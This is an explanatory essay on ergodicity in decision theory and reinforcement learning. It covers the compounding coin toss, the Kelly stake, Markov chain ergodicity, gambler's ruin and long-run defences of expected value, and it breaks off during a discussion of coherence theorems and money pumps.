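# Ergodicity assumptions in coherence arguments, reward averaging and agent design

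## Time averages, ensemble averages and three ways they come apart

A random quantity is ergodic if, with probability one, its time average equals its ensemble average. The time average is the mean along one very long run of a process, and the ensemble average is the mean across many parallel runs at one moment. With infinitely many runs, the ensemble average is the expected value. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) trace the question of when one average can replace the other to nineteenth-century statistical mechanics.

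Theories of rational choice and methods for building artificial agents both rely on averages. Decision theorists tell an agent to maximise expected utility, engineers train systems to maximise expected reward, and companies pool many people's judgements into one score. Often the person doing the averaging wants to know about a single agent over time but has computed a mean over possible outcomes, simulated episodes or a crowd. This substitution is sometimes harmless, but it can also make a loss look like a gain. The research programme called ergodicity economics is based on the claim that economists make the substitution without noticing. Defenders of expected utility reply that their theory never makes it.

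### The two averages in symbols

Write rₜ(i) for the reward that run i yields at step t. The ensemble average at step t is

E[rₜ] = limit, as N → ∞, of (1/N) × [rₜ(1) + rₜ(2) + … + rₜ(N)]

and the time average of run i is

r̄(i) = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × [r₁(i) + r₂(i) + … + r_T(i)].

The ensemble average E[rₜ] depends only on the step t, and the time average r̄(i) depends only on the run i, so for the two to be equal, E[rₜ] must be the same at every step and r̄(i) must equal that value in almost every run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its strict definition of ergodicity. It also defines a looser condition, asymptotic ergodicity, for processes that need time to settle. Under this condition, E[rₜ] may start at any value but must approach the common time average as t grows.

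A game can be called ergodic only with respect to a particular quantity. Suppose a player starts with a dollar, wins 50 cents whenever a fair coin lands heads and loses 40 cents whenever it lands tails. The player's wealth is not ergodic, because its mean rises by 5 cents a round and separate runs drift further apart. The change in wealth per round is ergodic, because its time average and ensemble average are both 5 cents. Peters and Gell-Mann use this example to show when it makes sense to maximize expected money. If gains and losses are additive, a player who picks the gamble with the highest expected change in wealth also does best over time.

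### Agents and what they maximise

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and the standard aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. This expectation is an ensemble average over all the runs the policy could produce.

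Decision theorists use a more general objective, expected utility. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a choice is the probability-weighted mean of those numbers. The formula does not involve repetition or time, so an outcome can be one prize or an entire life history.

An agent is risk-neutral about a quantity if it values a gamble at the expected amount of that quantity. An agent that is risk-neutral about money would pay up to $50 for an even chance of $100. Here too we need to specify the quantity, because an agent that is risk-neutral about the logarithm of its wealth is risk-averse about the wealth itself.

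### A coin toss with a rising mean and falling runs

Peters and Gell-Mann also consider a compounding version of their gamble, which has become the standard example. The player now stakes all their wealth on every toss. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The mean of the two factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round and after T rounds is 1.05ᵀ times the initial wealth.

In a single long run, wealth shrinks instead. Roughly half of the tosses are heads, so a typical pair of rounds has one head and one tail and multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The factor per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5.1%. By the law of large numbers, almost every run has a growth rate, defined as the long-run average change per round in the logarithm of wealth, of ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053.

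After 100 rounds, the mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount and the median is about 0.005 times. Someone who starts with $1,000 has an expected wealth of roughly $131,000, but will more likely than not have about five dollars or less.

Both figures are correct. A few very lucky runs pull the mean up. A run needs at least 56 heads in 100 to finish ahead, which happens about 14% of the time, and at least 62 to match the mean, which happens about 1% of the time. That luckiest 1% supplies around 98% of the ensemble average. The share of runs that are ahead also falls as play goes on, though not steadily. It is half after one round, a quarter after two and back to half after three, but by 1,000 rounds it is only about one in 7,000. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, simulated ten players for 1,000 rounds, and all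 ten ended with next to nothing.

### The Kelly stake

Now let the player stake a fraction f of its wealth each round and keep the rest back. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The mean factor is 1 + 0.05f, which is largest at f = 1, so a player who maximises expected wealth still stakes everything. The growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

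It peaks where the expression inside the last logarithm peaks. The derivative of that expression is 0.1 − 0.4f, which is zero at f = ¼. If a player stakes a quarter of its wealth each round, its wealth in a typical run grows by a factor of √1.0125, or about 0.6%, per round.

| Fraction staked | Mean, per round | Typical run, per round | Mean after 100 rounds (start = 1) | Median after 100 rounds (start = 1) |
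|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | +1.25% | +0.6% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| ½ | +2.5% | 0 | 11.8 | 1 |
| ¾ | +3.75% | −1.9% | 39.7 | 0.15 |
| 1 | +5% | −5.1% | 131 | 0.005 |

Every increase in the stake raises mean wealth. Raising it beyond a quarter of current wealth also slows growth in a typical run, and with a stake above half, wealth in a typical run shrinks.

The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do, but with errors. At even money, a gambler who stakes everything on each tip maximises expected capital but, if play never stops, goes broke with probability one. A gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed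 fraction, and stay ahead.

Kelly explained that he used the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums. His reason had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest, Kelly would advise maximising expected money. He also conceded that for a game that stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. Lecture notes from UCLA give a different reason for the same stake, one an economist would be likely to give, which is that it is optimal for an investor whose utility is the logarithm of the fortune.

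### When the two averages agree

Once an agent has settled on a policy, the MDP reduces to a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them and a reward for each move. Whether the time and ensemble averages agree depends largely on which states the chain can return to.

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) defines a state as recurrent if a chain that leaves it is certain to return, and transient if it might not. A closed class is a set of states that the chain cannot leave and in which it can reach any state from any other. Every finite chain ends up in a closed class. A chain is irreducible if all its states form one closed class, unichain if it has one closed class and perhaps some transient states, and multichain if it has two or more closed classes. An absorbing state is a closed class with a single member.

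Baumann and colleagues prove two results in their 2026 paper for Markov chains with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current move. One applies to chains that are irreducible (every state can be reached from every other) and aperiodic (returns to a state are not confined to multiples of some interval longer than one step). Such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a probability distribution over the states that stays the same after each step. If the chain starts in that distribution, its rewards are ergodic in the strict sense. The expected reward is the same at every step because the distribution over states never changes, and by the law of large numbers for Markov chains, the long-run average reward equals that expected reward in almost every run.

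Even without the special starting point, and with transient states allowed, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic if the chain is aperiodic and has one recurrent class. From any start, the distribution over states converges geometrically fast to the stationary one, and the expected reward converges with it. This condition and the earlier one are sufficient but not necessary, since a process that gives the same reward at every step is ergodic for any chain.

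An MDP contains one such chain for every policy, so researchers classify MDPs by the chains their policies can produce. In the scheme of *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), an MDP is ergodic if every deterministic policy yields a single recurrent class and unichain if every one yields a unichain. In a communicating MDP, every state can be reached from every other under some policy. A weakly communicating MDP may also have some states that are transient under every policy. Multichain MDPs are the broadest class and may contain states that the agent can never leave. In practice, the best long-run average reward that any policy can achieve is the same from every starting state in a weakly communicating MDP but can vary with the starting state in a multichain one (*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, 2026).

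Ergodicity depends on the policy as well as the environment, so even a communicating MDP can have non-ergodic policies. For example, an agent may be able to walk freely between two rooms but have a policy of staying put. Under that policy each room is a closed class, and the agent's long-run average reward depends entirely on where it starts.

### A single absorbing state

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has a higher average reward for a single trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely end up destroyed and earn nothing from then on.

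In this example, the two averages agree in the long run. Under the direct-route policy the chain has one closed class, the destroyed state, so the theorem for chains with one recurrent class applies. The time average is zero in almost every run. The ensemble average is 89 points on the first trip, falls by 1% with each further trip, and also tends to zero. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity. That is true under their strict definition, because the expected reward changes from step to step, but not under the asymptotic one.

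The mistake is to treat the average reward on an early trip as a guide to later trips. An agent can avoid it and still maximise expected value, provided it uses a long enough horizon. The expected total from n trips is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) points by the direct route and 80n by the safe route, and the safe route's total is higher from the 23rd trip onwards. An agent that has to choose one route for all its trips will therefore pick the direct route if it maximises expected return over 20 trips, and the safe route if it does so over 30.

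### Several closed classes

The repair stops working if there is a second closed class. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent into one of two rooms with no way out, where one room gives 1 point per step and the other gives 0. The ensemble average is ½ at every step, but the time average is 1 in half of all runs and 0 in the other half. Longer runs don't remove the difference, because the time average is a random number determined by the first toss. Baumann and colleagues give a version in which the delivery robot may start in a small town or a big city, with different odds of destruction in each. A policy tuned to the average of the two places may be wrong for both.

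Pólya's urn is a subtler example. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. With probability one, the share of red balls settles down to a limit, but the limit differs between runs. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the limit's distribution from this start as uniform between 0 and 1, so a final share near 10% red is as likely as one near 50%. The ensemble average of the share stays at one half throughout. Wheeler, in *Function-Coherent Gambles*, uses the urn as an example of broken ergodicity because this average does not describe the behaviour of any individual urn.

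The urn resembles the two rooms because of a result in Pemantle's survey. Given that the share of red tends to some number p, the draws behave exactly like independent tosses of a coin that lands red with probability p. Watching an urn is therefore equivalent to watching somebody pick a biased coin at random, once, and then toss it for ever. Each run looks stable from within, and an observer who sees only that run cannot learn that other limits were possible. The urn differs from the rooms in that no single draw determines the result, and it never returns to an earlier state because its contents grow for ever.

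Small changes to the rules can make the long-run average the same across almost all runs. Suppose that each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. The single ball of the other colour is enough to make the share of red converge to one half in almost every run, even though one would expect adding so many balls of the drawn colour to make early luck matter more. Similarly, if the agent in the two-room example has a one-in-a-million chance per step of crossing from either room to the other, its time average converges to ½ in almost every run, although this may take a very long time.

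### Compounding growth

The coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 has no state that traps the player. Wealth never hits zero, and a player who has fallen to a thousandth of their starting wealth can in principle recover. Neither theorem applies to this game either. The reward in each round is a fraction of current wealth, so it depends on all the tosses so far, not only the latest. Making wealth part of the state restores the Markov property, as Baumann and colleagues note, but the chain then has infinitely many states and no stationary distribution.

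A player who stakes everything each round can never lose more than the starting sum in total, so the average change in money per round tends to zero in almost every run. The expected change per round, however, grows by 5% a round without limit. The gap between the two averages therefore widens with time, whereas in the delivery robot example it shrinks.

For a product of N independent factors, each equal to x₁ with probability p or x₂ with probability q, Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes* gives the mean as (px₁ + qx₂)ᴺ and the most probable value as (x₁ᵖx₂^q)ᴺ. The mean is larger whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, and its ratio to the most probable value grows exponentially with N. Physicists find the same effect in any quantity that scales exponentially with system size. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) contains the general calculation, in which exponentially rare cases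 dominate the average but contribute nothing to the typical value.

In the coin toss, the runs that contribute most to the mean have about 71% heads. Each extra head raises a run's final wealth but, past the halfway mark, makes such runs rarer, and the two effects balance when heads make up 1.5/(1.5 + 0.6) of the tosses. After 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which a fair coin produces less than twice in 100,000 attempts. A simulation of 10,000 players will therefore most likely contain no such run, and its average will then tend to be less than half of the true mean of 131.

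Averaging the change in the logarithm of wealth per round does help. This quantity is ergodic, with a time average and an ensemble average of −0.053, and someone who looks at that number will decline to stake everything. The logarithm is the right choice only when gains and losses multiply. In the game that pays 50 cents or costs 40, they add, so the quantity to average is the change in money.

A process can combine two of these failures. Kelly's gambler stakes everything at even money each round on tips that are right with probability q. The first wrong tip leaves him with nothing, so zero is an absorbing state, as destruction is for the robot. The robot's expected reward falls along with its chance of survival, but the gambler's expected capital is multiplied by 2q each round, because he survives with probability q and doubles his capital if he does. Expected capital therefore grows when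 q is above one half. With tips that are right 60% of the time, after 20 rounds expected capital is 38 times the start, and about one gambler in 27,000 still has any money. The theorem that settled the robot's case does not apply here, because it needs finitely many states and the gambler's capital has no upper limit.

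## The argument that expected value wins in the long run

A common defence of expected value appeals to repetition. A single bet may turn out badly, but somebody who makes many bets, and always takes the option with the higher mean, will almost certainly finish ahead. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent faces a long series of choices, and the payoffs add up.
2. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff per choice will almost certainly be close to its expected value.
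3. A policy of always taking the higher expected value will therefore almost certainly end with a larger total than a policy of taking the lower one.
4. The agent prefers the policy that almost certainly ends with more.
5. So the agent should take the higher expected value on each occasion.

The argument uses the law of large numbers to replace a time average with an ensemble average. If the payoffs are independent, with mean μ (the ensemble average) and standard deviation at most σ, then by Chebyshev's inequality the time average of n payoffs differs from μ by more than ε with probability at most σ²/(nε²).

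Philosophers mostly argue about the last two steps, which are claims about rationality. The mathematics in the earlier steps is sound, but it applies only when there are many choices, no choice ends the series, and the payoffs are independent, additive and of bounded variance.

### When the conditions fail

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes a bet he offered some colleagues over lunch. They would name a side of a coin, then win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. The expected gain is $50 and the standard deviation is $150.

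The law of large numbers provides little assurance over a few rounds. Someone who takes this bet once has a 50% chance of losing money, and someone who takes it ten times has a 17% chance. Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that over 100 bets the chance of a loss drops to about 1 in 2,300. A long series can also behave like a short one if the stakes of one choice far outweigh all the others.

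Without independence, more rounds may not bring the average any closer to the expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, points out that if one toss settles all 100 bets, the only possible results are a gain of $20,000 and a loss of $10,000, each with probability one half. As in the two-room example, a single early event fixes the average. Under weaker dependence, where each payoff has variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ > 0, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many rounds are played.

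If the bets are independent but the stakes double every round, the variance has no bound. The latest stake is always about as large as all the earlier ones combined, and the chance of being behind tends to one third instead of zero.

When gains and losses multiply, an agent who takes the option with the higher expected value every round can be almost sure to lose money, as in a coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6.

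### Gambler's ruin

Suppose a player takes Samuelson's bet again and again, but has to stop for good when the money runs out. Count wealth in units of $100, and let r be the probability that it ever falls one unit below its present level. Tails does this at once. Heads puts the player two units up, so wealth then has to fall by three units, which has probability r³ because each unit is a fresh start. Therefore

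r = ½ + ½r³, or (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0.

The root r = 1 would make the fall certain, which can't be right when wealth drifts upwards, so r = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. A player who starts with k units goes broke with probability 0.618ᵏ, which is 62% from $100, 9% from $500 and 0.8% from $1,000. For even-money bets of one unit, won with probability p > ½, the same reasoning gives the textbook formula r = (1 − p)/p.

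More rounds don't reduce these probabilities. The player's time average is $0 a round in runs that end in ruin and $50 a round in the rest, and the ensemble average matches neither figure.

Ruin can also change which option is better. Suppose a player with $100 can choose, every round, between the bet and a sure $40. The bet has the higher expected value, but a player who always bets has an expected long-run average of only 0.382 × $50, or about $19 a round. It would be better to take the $40 until the player has built up a reserve, and bet after that. A player will see this by working out expected value over the whole series rather than one round at a time. Samuelson similarly remarked that casino managers can make the chance of ruin small but can never be sure that a run of luck won't bankrupt the casino.

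### Armstrong's convergence result

In 2009 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proved a long-run result for agents who reject the independence axiom. This axiom says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, must not reverse the preference between them. Armstrong takes a utility scale as given, keeps the other standard axioms and adds two assumptions. First, the agent is not risk-loving, so it never prefers a lottery with mean μ to a certain μ. Second, it treats narrow lotteries as nearly certain, so for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent prefers any lottery with mean μ > 0 and standard deviation below δμ to a certain (1 − ε)μ.

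Now offer this agent n independent lotteries, each with mean β > 0 and standard deviation below K. Together they have mean nβ and standard deviation below K√n. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore below K/(β√n), which is less than δ once n exceeds (K/(βδ))². The agent then values the whole package above a sure payment of (1 − ε)nβ. If it refused more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the rest would have a combined mean below (1 − ε)nβ, and an agent that is not risk-loving values them at no more than that mean. So it must accept at least a fraction 1 − ε. With Samuelson's bet, the standard deviation is three times the mean for a single bet, 30% of the mean for 100 bets and 3% for 10,000.

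The proof fails under compounding because the distribution of wealth widens relative to its mean. Over n rounds of the 1.5-or-0.6 coin toss, the standard deviation of final wealth divided by its mean is about √(1.184ⁿ − 1). This ratio is 0.43 after one round, 2.1 after ten and about 4,600 after 100, so the assumption that the lotteries are narrow doesn't hold. One could use the logarithm of wealth as the given scale, since logarithms do add. The agent would then approach the Kelly rule instead of maximising expected money. Armstrong's theorem pushes an agent towards the mean of whichever additive quantity somebody has already chosen.

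### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

One of Samuelson's colleagues refused the bet, saying he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. Samuelson thought this was a fallacy. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every wealth level the series could reach must also refuse the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, such a person would rather not take the hundredth, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

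An agent with utility −e^(−w/200), where w is wealth in dollars, refuses a fair coin flip that wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails, because the bet multiplies its expected disutility by ½(e⁻¹ + e^0.5) ≈ 1.0083. A hundred independent bets multiply it by 1.0083¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.29, so the agent would pay up to about $165 to avoid the package, even though its expected gain is $5,000. The outcomes that contribute most to the agent's expected disutility have about 18 heads in 100 flips, and the probability of 18 or fewer heads is about 3 in 100 billion.

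Few people have preferences like that. Thoma shows in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) that if somebody refuses the bet at every wealth level, an extra dollar must give them at most 0.2% as much utility when they are $2,000 richer as when they are $100 poorer. Samuelson himself warned against applying his theorem to people who would accept single bets if they were richer. Ross, in *Adding Risks* (1999), found a general condition under which an expected-utility maximiser will accept a long enough series of favourable bets. In Zhao's statement of it, the bets must be independent and well-behaved, and U(x)e^(ax) must tend to zero as x → −∞ for every a > 0, which means that the disutility of a loss must grow more slowly than any exponential. This is enough because the chance of finishing behind falls exponentially with the number of bets, which outweighs the growing disutility of the possible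 losses.

Stefánsson argues that Samuelson's proof relies on a dominance principle. Under this principle, an agent that would decline a further bet after every possible outcome of a package must prefer the package without that bet. Expected utility theory entails the principle. But a person who cares about the spread of the whole package has reason to reject the principle, since they may want to decline an extra bet after each outcome even though adding it improves the overall distribution. Samuelson's proof therefore shows that the colleague is irrational only if we assume much of what is in dispute.

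Samuelson also explained that the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Their expected total is $50, the same as for the single large bet, but the standard deviation falls from $150 to $15. Dividing a fixed stake among many bets reduces risk in a way that adding full-sized bets does not.

### Does risk aversion survive the long run?

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory makes room for the colleague's preferences. With outcomes ranked from worst to best as u₁, …, uₙ, the value of a gamble is

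REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(uⱼ or better)) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 2, …, n,

where r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility is linear in money, it equals the expected payoff of the worse of two independent tries at the gamble. An agent with that function values Samuelson's bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 and refuses it, but values 100 bets at more than $4,000. Its deduction for risk is $75 on a single bet and less than $10 a bet on the package.

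Thoma argues that this apparent success undermines the theory. People face risky choices all their lives, so a rational agent should think of each one as part of a long series. A resolute agent, which picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, will then take Samuelson's bet every time. For small stakes it behaves much like an expected-utility maximiser, without the everyday caution that motivated Buchak's theory.

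The agent could instead predict its own later choices and reason backwards from the last one. It would then refuse every bet in the series, although at the start it would have paid thousands of dollars to bind itself to accept them all. Or it could group its choices however it likes. With the risk function r(p) = p², it refuses two bets considered together but accepts three, so its choices could no longer be predicted from its risk function alone.

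Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that there are too many exceptions. Some agents never switch to the riskier option. A risk-averse agent will prefer a certain 1 to a coin flip for 2 or 0 however often the choice recurs, and an agent with exponential utility may keep preferring the certain option even when the gamble has a higher mean. Other agents switch too late for it to matter. Suppose one charity is sure to cure one person of blindness and another has a 1% chance of curing 101. If v is the number of people cured, an agent with utility √v needs about 2,540 repetitions before it prefers the risky charity, and one with utility ln(v + 1) needs 5,060.

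For the rule r(p) = p², Wilkinson mistakenly gives a figure of only 11 repetitions. After 11 tries, the risky charity has about a 10% chance of having cured anyone, and its risk-weighted value is about 1.1, compared with 11 for the safe charity. The correct figure is above 300,000, which strengthens Wilkinson's argument.

Wilkinson also concedes too much to expected value in one theorem, which states that agents eventually agree with expected value if their absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′, a measure of caution at each level of wealth) strictly rises or strictly falls. The utility function −e^(−w/200) − e^(−w/100) is a counterexample. Its absolute risk aversion falls steadily with wealth, but an agent with this utility refuses any number of Samuelson's bets, because each additional bet lowers the expected value of both terms. Ross's condition rules this function out.

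Wilkinson's most important exceptions are rare choices with very high stakes, such as a political leader's decision whether to start a war. However many smaller gambles surround a choice, a risk-averse theory will diverge from expected value again if the stakes of that choice are high enough. This is compatible with Thoma's claim, which was mainly about small stakes. Wilkinson and Thoma disagree about whether divergence in rare cases is enough to make a theory a real alternative to expected value. Wilkinson seems right that it is, since those are the cases where a wrong answer does the most harm, and they include choices that could end the series.

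Zhao applies the long-run argument to moral decisions. An official can respond to an outbreak in a way that saves 400 people for certain, or in a way that has an even chance of saving 1,000 people or nobody. Many people would choose the certain option. But if officials face 100 such outbreaks with independent results, there is only a 2.8% chance that the risky policy saves no more people than the safe one. Zhao argues that each official should therefore follow the policy that nearly everybody would prefer for the whole series. The series can include other people's decisions, and an official who faces one outbreak may be one of hundreds around the world, which partly answers the worry about rare choices. The argument is also stronger because lives saved in different places add up. The total across many cases is what matters morally here, so the argument doesn't use the average as a proxy for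 how a single agent fares.

The argument has gaps. Ross's condition concerns accepting a series of bets in place of a riskless status quo, but Zhao needs a preference between two risky series and only sketches the step from one to the other. Zhao also accepts that the argument fails for agents with few decisions left and for a decision much larger than all the others. The argument also does not extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because the answer is the same on every occasion and so the outcomes are not independent. An error that all the officials share in their estimates would also break independence.

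### Kelly against Samuelson

When bets compound, the long-run argument favours the Kelly rule over maximising expected money, because the Kelly gambler almost surely finishes ahead. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson accepts that such a gambler will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", but he denies that this gives him a reason to bet the same way if his tastes for risk are different.

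Samuelson had already explained in 1963 why the probability of finishing ahead is a poor guide to choosing between gambles. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y brings nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z will probably beat X. X beats Z only when X brings its small gain and Z brings its small loss, which happens about a quarter of the time. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to finish ahead will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

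Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, says that the Kelly rule gives the highest long-run growth, maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach large goals. Ziemba also concedes that it can call for extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks good. These advantages are good reasons to use the rule for an investor who cares about median wealth or reaching a target, but they don't refute Samuelson, whose investor cares about expected utility.

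### Planning for runs that almost never happen

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) work out what Paul Samuelson's investor does over a long horizon. They use large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of an atypical average shrinks as a series gets longer. The simplest case is power utility, u(w) = w^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. An agent is risk-neutral when η = 0, and its choices approach those of an agent with logarithmic utility as η approaches 1.

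Their method is easy to follow on the coin toss. The agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth every round for T rounds. If a share q of the tosses are heads, and initial wealth is 1, final wealth is exp[T × g(f, q)], where

g(f, q) = q ln(1 + 0.5f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − 0.4f).

For large T, the probability that a fair coin gives a share close to q is roughly exp[−T × I(q)], where

I(q) = ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

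This rate function is zero at q = ½ and positive everywhere else, so any other share of heads becomes exponentially rare. Multiplying the probability by w^(1−η) shows how much runs with share q contribute to the expectation of w^(1−η):

exp{T × [(1 − η)g(f, q) − I(q)]}.

As T grows, the value of q with the largest exponent swamps all the others. Eden and colleagues call it the dominating frequency. Here it satisfies

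q/(1 − q) = [(1 + 0.5f)/(1 − 0.4f)]^(1−η).

Dividing the largest exponent by 1 − η gives the steady growth rate that the agent would consider just as good as the gamble:

C(f) = max over q of [g(f, q) − I(q)/(1 − η)], if η < 1

C(f) = min over q of [g(f, q) + I(q)/(η − 1)], if η > 1.

The maximum turns into a minimum because dividing by a negative number reverses the order. An agent therefore acts as if it will be lucky when η is below 1 and unlucky when η is above 1.

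With square-root utility (η = ½), the best stake is half of wealth. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1.25 and tails by 0.8, so wealth doesn't grow in a typical run. The ratio of these factors is 1.5625, its square root is 1.25, and the dominating share of heads is 1.25/2.25, or about 55.6%. A fair coin gives at least that share in about one in 4,500 runs of 1,000 rounds, and in fewer than one in 10²⁸ runs of 10,000 rounds. With independent tosses and power utility, the best stake is the same at every horizon, so the agent keeps staking half even as the runs that justify the stake become rarer.

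| Risk aversion η | Best stake | Dominating share of heads | Typical run, per round | Equally good steady growth, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 71.4% | −5.1% | +5% |
| ½ | 50% | 55.6% | 0 | +1.25% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 25% | 50% | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 47.2% | +0.47% | +0.31% |

Only the logarithmic agent plans for typical runs. As η approaches 1 from either side, the factor multiplying I(q) grows without limit, so runs in which the share of heads differs from one half stop affecting the agent's stake. The Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads with probability q is 4.5q − 2, and at q = 55.6% it equals the square-root agent's stake of one half. Eden and colleagues prove this connection in general for repeatedly rebalanced portfolios. An investor with power utility holds the Kelly portfolio for some set of frequencies, but usually not for the frequencies that will almost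 certainly occur.

Such an investor also has little use for a forecast. If the horizon is long enough, it would not give up any fixed fraction of its growth rate, however small, to learn the exact share of good and bad years in advance. A forecast helps in all the runs where the dominating frequency does not occur, but those runs contribute almost nothing to expected utility.

Utility functions that are unbounded in both directions make the agent weigh the hope of extreme gains against the fear of ruin. In an example from Eden and colleagues, a stock returns 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the rest, while cash loses 3% every period. A risk-neutral investor would put everything in the stock. An investor with utility w − 1/w is nearly risk-neutral when rich but dreads ruin, and puts about 87% in the stock. Full investment would almost never end in ruin over a long horizon, so this caution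 would puzzle an observer who sees only what normally happens. Bounding the utility function doesn't necessarily remove the effect, since Eden and colleagues also describe bounded functions for which outcome frequencies that almost never occur determine the best action.

These results show that an expected-utility maximiser does not, in general, choose what works best in a typical run. Expected utility theory doesn't require it to, so pointing out that typical runs fall short of the mean doesn't refute the theory. But when growth compounds, defenders can't use the law of large numbers to justify the theory either, because the law describes typical runs and the agent is planning for atypical ones.

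Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over very long horizons. They mention one view on which fear of catastrophe belongs in a theory of rational choice, and another on which people moved by negligible chances of enormous rewards are fanatics. They also note that the decisive frequencies essentially never occur, so in practice an agent can't learn their probabilities by observation and has to infer them from a model of the process.

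## Whether coherence theorems assume ergodicity

Long-run defences of expected value rely on many bets. Another family of arguments relies instead on whether an agent's preferences are consistent at a single moment, and supports expected utility rather than expected money. Writers on AI safety call the results behind these arguments coherence theorems. Such a theorem would show that unless an agent's choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility, somebody can lead it into a dominated choice, one that is worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

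### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Most of these arguments build on a result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
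- **Independence.** This is the axiom that Armstrong's agents reject. An agent that prefers X to Y keeps that preference when both are mixed, at the same probability, with a third lottery Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

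The averaging in this theorem comes from replacing one lottery with another. Suppose the possible prizes are $0, $40 and $100, with a utility of 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. If the agent is indifferent between a sure $40 and a 60% chance of $100, then $40 has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose the agent faces a coin flip between $40 and $100. By independence, replacing the $40 with the 60% chance makes the flip no better or worse, and the result is an 80% chance of $100. The flip's expected utility is the same number, ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8. It is the chance of the best prize in a lottery the agent likes as much as the flip, and this interpretation doesn't require the coin to be flipped more than once.

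### Losing money in every state of the world

One argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more. Starting with A, the academic pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. The academic then has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

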